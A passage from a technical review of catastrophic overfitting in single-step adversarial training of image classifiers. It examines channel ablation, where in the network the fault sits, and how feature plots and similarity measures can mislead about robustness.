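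The first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has 64 filters, each of which produces its own map of the image, called a channel. He et al. ran the training images, with their FGSM perturbations, through this layer and measured how much each channel's output varied. After the collapse, a few channels varied far more than any had before, while many others barely responded.

They then removed the highest-variance channel, which lowered FGSM accuracy to 13.0%. They did the same in a healthy ResNet-18 and in a WideResNet, a larger network whose first layer has only 16 channels.

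| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | FGSM accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy ResNet-18 | 75.2% → 74.8% | 50.0% → 47.4% |
| Collapsed ResNet-18 | 75.9% → 76.3% | 99.3% → 13.0% |
| Healthy WideResNet | 76.4% → 56.5% | 51.2% → 31.7% |
| Collapsed WideResNet | 79.2% → 68.8% | 99.5% → 7.1% |

(The paper's text gives the clean change in the collapsed ResNet-18 as a gain of 0.4 points and its table as a loss of 0.4, which makes no practical difference.)

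In the ResNet-18, the channel mattered a great deal for FGSM images and hardly at all for clean ones. He and colleagues conclude that it detects the self-information in the perturbation, while other channels recognise the image. In the WideResNet, however, removing the channel lowered the collapsed network's clean accuracy by 10.4 points, so it was also helping to classify clean images.

The cut alone did not make either collapsed network robust. PGD accuracy reached only about 2% in the ResNet-18 and 0.1% in the WideResNet. When the researchers set the ResNet-18 channel's weights to zero and resumed FGSM training, robustness to PGD returned quickly and lasted for some epochs before the next collapse. The rest of the network must have kept much of what it needed to recover robustness so quickly.

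The channels with the highest variance also had the filters whose weights varied most, and such filters usually pick up fine detail. The Laplace-like filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network was of this kind.

### Channels that react to the perturbation

High variance is a crude way to find the channels responsible, because a channel can vary a lot just because it is good at recognising images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked instead for channels whose output changes when the perturbation is added. They measured the distance between the activations for a clean image and its perturbed version at five points in a ResNet-18, labelled A to E, each just after an activation function.

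During stable training these differences settled at small values at points A, B and C, but at the collapse they jumped. At point A, most channels still reacted weakly and a few reacted very strongly, the same few for different images. Setting those channels to zero raised accuracy on attacked images and lowered clean accuracy only slightly. Removing the same number of channels chosen by variance gave lower accuracy on both.

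This is a better criterion than variance, but the accuracy on attacked images is easy to misread because the researchers built the perturbations against the intact network and then tested them on the cut one. A perturbation that works by exciting a few channels will fail once those channels are gone. An attacker who recomputed the gradients after the cut might find other perturbations that work, so the test identifies the channels that the original attack used but doesn't show that the remaining network is robust.

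In their more informative training experiments, they penalized the difference between the activations for the FGSM image and those for the same image at its starting perturbation, applying the penalty at one point in the network at a time. They trained the networks with FGSM-MEP at a budget of 12/255, where FGSM-MEP alone collapses.

| Point of the penalty | Outcome as the penalty strength rose from 100 to 1,000 |
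|---|---|
| A | Collapse at 100 and 200, no learning at 400 and 1,000 |
| B | Collapse at 100, stable from 200 upwards |
| C | Collapse at every strength |
| D | Collapse at every strength |
| E | Collapse at 100, 200 and 400, no learning at 1,000 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the penalty's success at B to B's greater sensitivity to the collapse. But the penalty failed at A, where they had just found that a handful of channels carried most of the reaction. That failure is hard to reconcile with a simple account of where the overfitting sits. Finding where a symptom is strongest doesn't seem to show where an intervention will work.

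They also ran the experiment in reverse. At 8/255, where FGSM-MEP is stable, they picked the channels at B with the largest differences. They added one loss term that rewarded even larger differences and another that trained the network to classify perturbed images correctly without those channels. The network collapsed when they used the top 10% of channels. The top 1% was too few to cause collapse, and training failed to converge with the top 20%. Choosing the top 10% by variance also made training hard.

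Large differences in a limited group of channels can therefore produce a collapse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the added loss does much more than create large differences. It also explicitly trains the other channels to work without the selected ones, so it creates the separation it was meant to test.

### Weights far from the average

Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that collapsed networks had weights far from their layer's average size, while stable networks did not. This agrees with the large weights in early layers reported in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*. It doesn't narrow down where the overfitting sits, though, because the penalty they used to prevent collapse covered every convolutional layer.

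Clipping the extreme weights helped only partly. Training became unstable and could collapse again at any time, so the network can apparently rebuild what the clipping removes. Some shortcuts also don't need outliers. In the same paper's tests on "unlearnable" images, networks trained on images with very strong perturbations showed no weight outliers. A strong enough pattern can drive the prediction through weights of ordinary size. FGSM perturbations are faint, which may be why a network needs a few very large weights to use them.

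### Is the fault local or spread out?

Three research groups independently found that a small part of the network, usually near the input, accounts for its strange behaviour on FGSM images. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who first traced a collapse to a single filter, could not identify any responsible filters in deep networks.

The disagreement may come from what "responsible" means. In the four-filter network, zeroing one filter restored most of the gradient alignment, so that filter accounted for the bent loss surface. Removing He and colleagues' channel destroyed the network's resistance to FGSM but left it almost as vulnerable to PGD as before. By the standard of the four-filter experiment, that channel only made FGSM images easy to classify and did not cause the failure. He and colleagues also trained without weight decay, which could concentrate in one channel an effect that would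 otherwise be spread over several.

Several interventions suggest that the overfitting isn't confined to the first layers. Shifting only the first layer's weights didn't prevent a collapse. In the 2026 experiments, retraining only the first layers didn't fix the random-start runs. Replacing those layers did, but it fixed only one in three FGSM-MEP runs. If the damage were entirely in the first layers, replacing them should have worked in both cases, unless FGSM-MEP training brings the damage back faster.

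A collapsed network also seems to keep much of its ability to classify images. Zhao and colleagues found that a collapsed FGSM-MEP network had 89.81% accuracy on clean images and 89.64% when they added random noise of up to 16/255, compared with 72.84% and 72.06% for a stable network. When they used such noise as a defence, a collapsed network trained at 16/255 reached 43.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is more because the perturbations are fragile than because the network is robust, since an attacker who averaged gradients over many noisy copies would probably lower the accuracy much further.

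A possible explanation for most of these results is that early and late layers play different roles. The early layers learn to amplify some fine-grained pattern in the perturbation, and the later layers learn to rely on the amplified pattern. Deleting the early part immediately breaks the response to FGSM. It doesn't restore robustness, because the later layers have stopped maintaining features that survive an attack, and only further training can bring those back. This is a guess, but it explains why deletion alone gives 2% accuracy under PGD while deletion followed by training gives a robust network.

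Grafting layers from one checkpoint onto another would directly test where the overfitting sits. The weights hardly change over 100 batches, so layers from checkpoints on either side of a collapse should still fit together. A researcher could combine the first k layers of the collapsed checkpoint with the remaining layers of the robust one, re-estimate the activation averages as Pan did, and measure PGD accuracy for every k, then repeat the test with the checkpoints swapped. If a graft with five collapsed layers were as vulnerable as the whole collapsed network, the fault would be in the early layers. A gradual decline in PGD accuracy as k grew would mean that the fault was spread across the layers.

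The evidence so far comes almost entirely from ResNets and CIFAR-10. Most layers of a vision transformer have no convolutional filters, and it isn't known what would take the place of a noise-amplifying channel there.

### Must an early fault show in the penultimate layer?

Whatever happens in the first layers can change the predicted label only by changing the penultimate-layer features h. This puts a lower limit on how far h has to move. Suppose the clean image has a margin m between the score of its true class y and that of another class k. For an attack to make k win, it has to turn h into some h′ with

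$$\lVert h-h'\rVert_2 \;>\; \frac{m}{\lVert w_y-w_k\rVert_2}$$

where $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the two class templates. With a margin of 6 and templates 1.5 apart, the features must move by more than 4.

A fault in an early layer that makes the network lose its robustness must be visible in the features h, but only on images that expose it. The features can look normal on clean images and, after a collapse, on FGSM images too, since those no longer fool the network. A PGD image will shift h, but you can't tell from the shift which layer caused it, because a noisy filter in layer 1 and a sensitive layer 16 could move h the same way.

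Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, measured something close to this. They attacked each image with both FGSM and PGD-7 and took the distance between the two resulting lists of class scores. Since the scores are a linear function of h, a gap between the scores means a gap between the features. In 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap was small early in training under every method. It grew rapidly when FGSM training collapsed, at about epoch 30 for plain FGSM and about epoch 180 for FGSM with a random start. Under PGD-7 training it stayed stable. On handwritten digits the pattern was similar but less clear.

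They then added the gap to the training loss as a penalty. To save time, they computed it on one image per batch, using a three-step PGD attack. This prevented the collapse and gave 46% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack after 30 minutes of training. But a penalty on the final scores affects every layer, so its success doesn't help locate the fault.

The gap also depends on the scale of the scores. If a network multiplied all its scores by ten, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would be ten times larger, so part of the jump at the collapse could come from the network becoming more confident. Dividing the gap by the typical size of the scores would remove this effect.

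### Probing the features

A linear probe measures what information h holds, whether or not the network uses it. The researcher freezes the trained network, records h for many images and trains a new linear classifier to predict the class from h alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks on their CIFAR-10 images with injected features, then tested whether a linear probe could still classify the original photographs from h.

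Probe accuracy at first rose at a similar rate under FGSM and PGD training. It kept rising under PGD, but under FGSM it started to fall after the collapse at around epoch 8. The curvature of the loss stayed high after the collapse, so the fall in probe accuracy didn't come from the network becoming simpler again. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute it to the shortcut, since a network that relies on the injected patterns no longer needs information from the photographs.

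The probe's accuracy fell after the collapse, so the features themselves must have changed. If only the last layer had changed to ignore the photographs, the probe would have stayed accurate. The network lost its robustness almost at once, while the probe's accuracy declined over the following epochs. This is consistent with a network that first stops using these features and then gradually loses them.

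The result probably doesn't carry over to ordinary CIFAR-10, where the photograph is the only source of information in a clean image and clean accuracy often rises at the collapse. The network's last layer is a linear classifier on h, so a newly trained linear probe should be about as accurate as the network. On clean photographs, a probe would therefore score higher on the collapsed network, which has 89.81% clean accuracy, than on the robust network, which has 72.84%. Such a probe can show that a network has lost information about the photographs, but it can't distinguish a robust network from an ordinary accurate one.

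A harder version of the test could show whether the fault lies in the last layer or earlier. It would freeze the collapsed network up to h, the input to the last layer, train only a new last layer on PGD images, and then run a new attack on the combined network. If robustness returned, h would still contain features that survive an attack, and the old last layer would be at fault. If robustness stayed near zero, the fault would lie earlier.

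### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* measures how the last layer uses h. A feature that detects wheels can support both the car and lorry classes. It can't separate cars from lorries, but it helps separate both from cats, so it is useful when an attack has weakened more specific features.

A class score is a sum of products, one for each feature. The study lists these products separately and averages the lists over attacked test images of each class. It then compares each pair of classes by the cosine between their average lists. In an invented example with three features, for wheels, a low roof and a cargo bed, the list might be (2, 1, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 1) for lorries, which gives a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. If the network stopped using wheels, the lists would be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine would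 be 0.

The similarity score is the sum of the positive cosines over all ordered pairs of different classes. Ten classes make 90 such pairs, so the highest possible score is 90. In FGSM training the score rose between epoch 10 and the most robust checkpoint, as it does in PGD training, and then fell to 2.1 after the collapse, an average of about 0.02 per pair.

| Training budget and checkpoint | Similarity score | Robust accuracy |
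|---|---|---|
| 8/255, epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| 8/255, most robust checkpoint | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| 8/255, end of training | 9.0 | 42.5% |
| 16/255, most robust checkpoint | 17.5 | 31.3% |
| 16/255, end of training | 8.4 | 28.1% |

The collapsed network's value of 2.1 is far below all of these, including those of the networks that had gone through robust overfitting. So by this measure the collapse is visible in the penultimate layer, even though the weights change most clearly in the first layers.

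However, the score is an unreliable test of robustness. At 8/255, the network was more robust at the end of training than at epoch 10, but its score was about half as high. The score also falls in both kinds of overfitting, so a fall alone doesn't show which kind occurred, though its size and speed might. And because the study computes the lists on attacked images, a successful attack can lower the score by itself. If PGD turns the features of a car into those of a frog, the products for the car class shrink or change sign, and the car's list no longer resembles the lorry's, even if the network could still recognise a wheel in the clean photograph.

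## What plots of penultimate-layer features can show

Papers on adversarial defences often include a scatter plot of features from one of the network's last layers, in which each dot is an image and each colour is a class. A collapsed network can produce the tidy clusters that readers tend to take as a sign of a good network, because it labels most clean and FGSM images correctly. The failure appears only if the plot includes images from an attack that still works.

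### From 512 numbers to two

A ResNet-18 turns each image into a list h of 512 numbers, but a flat plot gives each image only two coordinates. Every plotting method therefore discards most of h, and the methods differ in what they keep.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in the 512-dimensional space along which the images differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. The plot places each image by its positions along these two directions. Two images can appear closer together than they really are but never farther apart, so a gap in a PCA plot is a real gap. Classes that overlap in the plot may still be separate in a direction that it leaves out. If ten class centres were all equally far apart, the best two directions would hold only 2/9, or 22%, of the variation between them.

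t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, tries to keep each image's neighbours close to it. For each image i, it turns the distances to the other images into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The software chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each image to give every image about the same effective number of neighbours, often around 30. It then computes similar probabilities from the positions of the dots on the page and moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. The method penalizes separating close neighbours heavily but putting unrelated images side by side only lightly.

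An image's true neighbours therefore usually land near it, but distances between clusters mean very little. Cluster sizes also mean very little, because $\sigma_i$ shrinks where images are crowded, so tight and loose clusters come out at similar sizes. When set to use few neighbours, t-SNE can even show clusters in random noise.

UMAP, a newer method, connects each image to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and lays out the resulting network by pulling linked dots together and pushing others apart. It shares most of t-SNE's weaknesses. One of its settings controls how tightly dots may pack, so the compactness of a cluster is partly the user's choice. Unlike standard t-SNE, UMAP can add new images to a finished map, which is convenient for plotting attacked images. But it places each new dot near the dots of the original images with the most similar features, so an attacked image whose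 features are far from every class can still appear inside a cluster.

### The plane through three class templates

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton use the network's last layer to choose the view. They pick three classes, find the plane that passes through the three class templates $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and project the features of images from those classes onto it. The two axes can be

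$$u_1 = \frac{w_2-w_1}{\lVert w_2-w_1\rVert}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}, \qquad r = (w_3-w_1) - \big((w_3-w_1)\cdot u_1\big)\,u_1$$

and the image's coordinates are $h\cdot u_1$ and $h\cdot u_2$.

This projection exactly preserves the differences between the three class scores. The difference $z_2 - z_1$ is $h\cdot(w_2-w_1)$, which is the first coordinate multiplied by the distance between the two templates. The difference $z_3 - z_1$ is a fixed combination of both coordinates. (Müller and colleagues append a 1 to h, so the constants in the last layer become part of the templates.) The borders between the three classes are therefore straight lines on the plot, and a dot on the wrong side of a line is an image for which the network scores the wrong class higher. t-SNE and UMAP preserve neither the score differences nor the straight borders.

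The plane shows only three of CIFAR-10's ten classes. If an attack makes the network classify a car as a frog, the image may still appear in the car region of a plot of cars, lorries and aeroplanes. There are 120 ways to choose three classes out of ten, and the choice affects what the plot reveals. *MaxSup* (2025), a study of label smoothing, plotted 80 random images per class and chose classes that look alike or that the network often confuses. For robustness, the natural choice is one class together with the two classes into which PGD most often pushes its images.

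### Plotting a network before and after the collapse

To reveal catastrophic overfitting, a plot must show the features of the same images in three versions (clean, perturbed by FGSM, and perturbed by strong PGD) at checkpoints from before and after it occurs.

1. Choose test images at random, including some that the network gets wrong, and keep the same ones throughout. Training images can be misleading. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, report a PGD-trained network with 98.2% accuracy under attack on training images and 44.2% on test images.
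2. Save the weights every 25 to 50 batches around the collapse, since it can take only 75 batches, and once more much later. For an averaged copy of the weights, re-estimate the activation averages first. Pan did this on 4,096 training images, and without it the averaged network scored no better than chance. A plot of it would have looked like a collapse.
3. Attack each checkpoint using its own gradients. For PGD, use many steps and several random starts, and keep the version of each image with the highest loss.
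4. Project all three versions together. The three-class plane makes this easy because it depends only on the templates. t-SNE has to run on all the versions at once.
5. Draw the class borders where the method allows it, and join each clean dot to its PGD dot.

An invented example with one feature shows why the PGD images are essential. The first class is centred at 0, the second at 10, and the boundary is at 5. The table shows one image of the first class in an overfitted network and in a robust one.

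| Version of the image | Overfitted network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 3 |
| PGD | 9 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the PGD image in the overfitted network ends up 4 past the boundary, close to the centre of the wrong class, while in the robust network it stays 1.5 short of the boundary. Without that row, the overfitted network would look better, because its FGSM image is 4.5 from the boundary, compared with 2 in the robust network, and its clusters would be tighter.

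The first two rows still show that something is wrong. FGSM is supposed to push an image towards the boundary, but here it moved the image closer to the centre of its own class, which means the attack has stopped working. A collapsed network may not show this sign, though. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed network at 16/255 was slightly less accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, so its FGSM dots would probably not have moved inwards on average.

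### What a good plot adds

Accuracy under PGD would also have exposed the overfitted network, but a plot can show where the attack moves the images. It can show whether most images of a class end up in one wrong class or scatter across several, and whether they stop just past the boundary or move into another cluster. In a series of plots, the dots nearest the boundary should cross first, since Pan found that images with small margins lose their robustness earliest.

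Plots could also help with the dispute over whether FGSM perturbations become noise or signal after a collapse. In He and colleagues' random-label test, the dots should stay close to their clean positions if the perturbation is noise, and move to the random label's cluster if the network uses the perturbation as a signal. Plots at successive checkpoints would show when this movement begins.

A very small network can be plotted without projection. Andriushchenko and Flammarion drew every filter of their four-filter network, along with the feature maps and gradients after the collapse. Their picture is more convincing than a t-SNE map because it leaves nothing out. Anyone plotting 512 features has to choose what to omit.

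### Published plots

Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, plotted a network that looks very much like a case of catastrophic overfitting, two years before that failure was named. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothes, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. They drew t-SNE maps of training images, clean test images, and test images attacked with FGSM and PGD. The maps plot the ten class scores, which come one step after the penultimate layer.

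They also measured how far each attack moved the images as a group. They averaged each class score over all clean images and over all attacked images, then averaged the ten absolute differences. In the table, ensemble training is Tramer and colleagues' method of adding perturbations from other networks, and provable training minimises a guaranteed bound on the worst-case loss. Song and colleagues' method, ATDA, adds penalties that pull the clean and FGSM scores together.

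| Training method | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Distance, clean to FGSM | Distance, clean to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 0.1% | 2.174 | 5.287 |
| Clean and FGSM images | 88.8% | 7.4% | 5.353 | 2.909 |
| Ensemble | 89.0% | 4.3% | 5.120 | 1.239 |
| Provable | 67.4% | 66.8% | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| ATDA | 78.2% | 68.6% | 0.005 | 0.019 |

In the second and third rows, FGSM moved the networks' average scores a long way, and further than PGD did, but it hardly lowered their accuracy, which PGD lowered drastically. The distances in these rows are therefore misleading about which attack does more harm.

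Part of the reason may be that the measure compares averages over all images. In the invented example, suppose an attack moved every image of the first class from 0 to 10 and every image of the second from 10 to 0. If the classes have equally many images, the average stays at 5, so the distance is zero although the network gets every image wrong. The measure can also be too large, since adding 5 to all ten scores increases the distance by 5 without changing any prediction.

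The last two networks have small distances and real robustness, which seems to give the measure some support, although ATDA's small distance is expected because its training loss includes that distance. The figure also has no PGD-trained network for comparison, although Song and colleagues trained one that reached 76.5% accuracy under PGD.

*Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses t-SNE maps more directly as evidence of robustness. For an ordinary network, its maps show clean images in their own clusters and attacked images in the clusters of wrong classes, as a useful plot should. With the paper's defence, the classes separate almost perfectly for both clean and attacked images, and the paper concludes that the features do not depend on whether an image has been attacked. The maps are reasonable evidence about the attacks they include, but t-SNE exaggerates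 separation, and the maps can't show what a stronger attack would do.

A t-SNE map can also show many attacks on a single image. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, attacked individual CIFAR-10 images 500 times each from random starting points and mapped the results to show that one image has many different adversarial versions. The shape of such a cloud may be informative, but its size isn't, because t-SNE spreads the 500 points across the plot whether they are far apart or nearly identical. They also report that the variance of a PGD-trained network's features grows with the perturbation budget, so some spreading under attack is normal even in a robust network.

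### Tight clusters don't show robustness

We should expect well-separated FGSM clusters after a collapse. He et al.'s collapsed network classified nearly all FGSM images correctly, and because its last layer is linear, the features of those images must lie on the correct sides of the decision boundaries. The clusters under the training attack therefore show the same thing as the high FGSM accuracy.

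Clusters can also tighten for reasons unrelated to attacks. Müller and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without label smoothing. Accuracy was nearly the same, 86.7% with smoothing and 86.8% without, but smoothing made the clusters much tighter. On CIFAR-100, one cluster was tight for training images but spread towards the centre of the plot for new ones. Pan and Yao's benchmark uses label smoothing for every method, so tight clusters there could come from the smoothing alone.

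Label smoothing alone doesn't make a network robust. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, trained a handwritten-digit classifier with it and no other defence. The classifier had 99.36% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under a 40-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.3.

They also explain why a robust network may look worse than an ordinary one on clean images. If the class scores are roughly linear near an image, the smallest perturbation that makes class k beat the true class y is about

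$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k \rVert_1}$$

The perturbation needed to change a network's prediction is roughly the gap between the class scores divided by how fast an attack can close that gap. A plot of clean examples can show the gap as distance from the border, but it can't show how fast an attack can close it. Suppose an ordinary network has a gap of 10 that an attack can close at a rate of 500, and a robust network has a gap of 2 and a rate of 40. The ordinary network's prediction changes at a perturbation of 0.02, or about 5/255, and the robust network's at 0.05, or about 13/255. The ordinary network's points would still be farther from the border on the plot.

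In the experiments, adversarial training shrank the gaps, but it made the network robust because it shrank the denominator much more. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted 54.97% accuracy at 8/255, and the network reached 56.22%. The formula was much less accurate on digits, predicting 56.73% when the network reached 95.25%. It would also predict poorly after a collapse, because it assumes that the scores are linear around the image.

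### When the attack in the plot is too weak

A plot with PGD images can still be misleading if the PGD attack fails. Pan's collapsed network had 86% accuracy against the three-step PGD attack, which used steps of 2/255. Starting from the clean image, that attack can change a pixel value by at most 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255. In a plot, it would have made the collapsed network look more robust than any healthy one.

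Using more attack steps doesn't always solve the problem. Pan's two unguarded runs that collapsed still had about 25% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 7.5% under AutoAttack. A plot using PGD-50 would have shown about a quarter of the images on the correct side of the decision boundary, but AutoAttack would have fooled the network on more than two thirds of those.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw the most extreme case in networks they trained with FGSM at 4/255 on ImageNet-100 images with injected class patterns. After the collapse, PGD could no longer find adversarial examples, but AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust. They hadn't seen PGD fail this way in ordinary catastrophic overfitting, where ten steps are normally enough, and on their other datasets the two attacks agreed. They attribute the failure to the curvature that defeats FGSM, which had become severe enough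 to hinder PGD as well.

The plot should also show AutoAttack's results, but AutoAttack's public code returns the clean image whenever none of its attacks succeeds. In the invented example, the robust network's image would then appear at 1 instead of 3.5, as if the attack hadn't moved it. It's better to plot the strongest PGD version of every image and mark the ones that AutoAttack breaks.

Plots of the loss surface can mislead in the same way. In their logit-squeezing study, Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around eight images along two random directions, for a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise and a penalty on large class scores. They took the smooth surfaces as a sign that the network wasn't merely making adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. But its accuracy was 52.30% under 20 PGD steps and 40.94% under 1,000. Two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional input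 space are unlikely to come near the one an attacker would choose, so a smooth plot is weak evidence about the loss in that direction.

The choice of images to plot can also matter. In one of the collapsed runs, Pan measured 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the 1,000 validation images, and the FGSM and PGD directions agreed well, with a cosine of 0.854. On test images, accuracy under PGD-50 was 25.6%. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation distribution, which is puzzling because training doesn't use those images. A plot of validation images would have looked healthy. The clean accuracy of 92.6% was a hint of the collapse, since the runs that stayed robust had 79% to 81%.

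### Numerical checks on the full features

Numbers computed from all 512 features avoid the distortions of a projection, although they depend just as much on the attack.

The simplest check is to measure the distance between an image's features under FGSM and under PGD. In the invented example, this distance is 8.5 in the overfitted network and 0.5 in the robust one. Dividing by the distance between class centres makes networks comparable, and gives 0.85 and 0.05. Xie and colleagues saw the corresponding gap in class scores jump at the collapse, and they interpret it as a sign that the network has fitted FGSM images and behaves arbitrarily on anything else. Because this check compares each image with itself, it also detects the attack that swaps two classes, which doesn't change the averages.

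**Representation similarity.** Cianfarani and colleagues used a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be tables of features for the same images, clean and attacked, with one row per image and each column's average subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the attacked images are arranged relative to one another exactly as the clean ones are, and near 0 when the two arrangements have nothing in common.

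In ordinary networks, the similarity between clean and PGD images was high in the early layers and fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In PGD-trained networks it stayed high until about the last ten layers. Those ten include the penultimate layer, whose features people usually plot, so the plotted features of clean and PGD images differ even in a robust network. The experiments in the main paper don't include an FGSM-trained network. I expect a collapsed one to show high similarity between clean and FGSM images and low similarity between clean and PGD images.

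CKA ignores rotations and reflections of the features, which is a serious limitation. The attack that swaps two classes leaves the arrangement of their features unchanged, so CKA is exactly 1 while accuracy is 0%. Real attacks don't move features this neatly, as the near-zero values in ordinary networks show, but a high CKA doesn't prove that a network is robust. Cianfarani and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that CKA can fail to detect the deletion of components that matter for accuracy. They argue that this doesn't affect their use of CKA, and they got similar results with other similarity measures.

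Comparing networks layer by layer could be more useful than comparing only their penultimate layers. In Cianfarani and colleagues' PGD training, robust overfitting appeared mainly in the later layers, whereas *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* found the largest changes in sensitivity in the early ones, so the two failures might look different. Pan's measurements make this less certain. Between a healthy checkpoint and a collapsed one, the weights changed most in the late layers, and eight large weight tensors accounted for 58% of the total squared change. Late layers have far more weights, which could explain much of this. Restoring the most changed 20% of the tensors to their healthy values raised PGD-10 accuracy on validation images only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

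Many penultimate-layer features are exactly zero for a given image, because the layer replaces negative values with zero. These zeros are easy to count, but the count depends on more than robustness. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) found that label smoothing gave sparser penultimate-layer features on handwritten digits, with most units responding mainly to one class. The count also depends on the network's architecture. In a ResNet-18, each feature is an average over several positions in the image, so it is zero only if the unit is inactive at all of them.

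It's more informative to count the units that an attack switches on or off. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, did this with a type of network whose on-off switches depend linearly on the image. Each switch has a flat boundary in image space, and an attack flips the switch by pushing the image across it. On images of handwritten digits and clothes, a 40-step PGD attack flipped fewer switches in PGD-trained networks than in ordinary ones, because the boundaries were farther from the images. The researchers also measured how much the routes through the network that were active for attacked images overlapped with those active for clean images of the other class. In a network that told 3s from 8s, the overlap was about four times as large with ordinary training as with PGD training.

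Rao and colleagues compared only ordinary and PGD training, so we can only guess how the count would change in a collapse. If a bent loss surface explains catastrophic overfitting, FGSM should flip few of the switches that matter for the label, while PGD should flip many. But a collapse might instead show up as large changes in a few channels, which a count of switches would miss.

Pan compared which images are hard for different networks by testing which of 500 validation images each could still classify under AutoAttack. The comparison used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average agreement was 0.82 across 16 healthy networks, but 0.386 for a collapsed network. The guarded networks had an agreement of 0.847 with other healthy networks, which Pan takes as evidence that they are really robust, since the same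 images are hard for both.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 0.386 comes from a single collapsed run. A baseline built from clean difficulty reached 0.79, so much of the agreement reflects images that are hard for any network. And if each image is scored only as pass or fail, τ depends on how many images each network passes. If a healthy network passes 50% of the images and a collapsed one passes only 10%, all of them among the healthy network's passes, τ is only 0.33 even though the two don't disagree about which images are easiest. A low τ may therefore show little more than low robust accuracy, which AutoAttack has already measured.

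### Testing whether the plots help

The papers by Song and Dong, and the one on class-aware domain adaptation, use plots to illustrate a method. None of them tests whether a reader could tell a collapsed network from a robust one by looking at the plots. A fair test would be to train many networks near the point where some random seeds collapse and others don't. The settings would be identical, except that half the networks would use label smoothing, to check whether tight clusters sway the readers. For each projection method, readers would sort the plots into collapsed and robust without seeing the accuracies, once with only clean and FGSM images and once with PGD images added.

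In a three-class plane, the task should be easy when the plots include PGD images, because the dots cross the drawn borders. It is harder with only clean and FGSM images. If readers consistently picked the collapsed networks as the robust ones, that would confirm the danger in the invented example. A useful comparison would be a simple rule that calls a network collapsed if FGSM moves most images closer to the centre of their own class.
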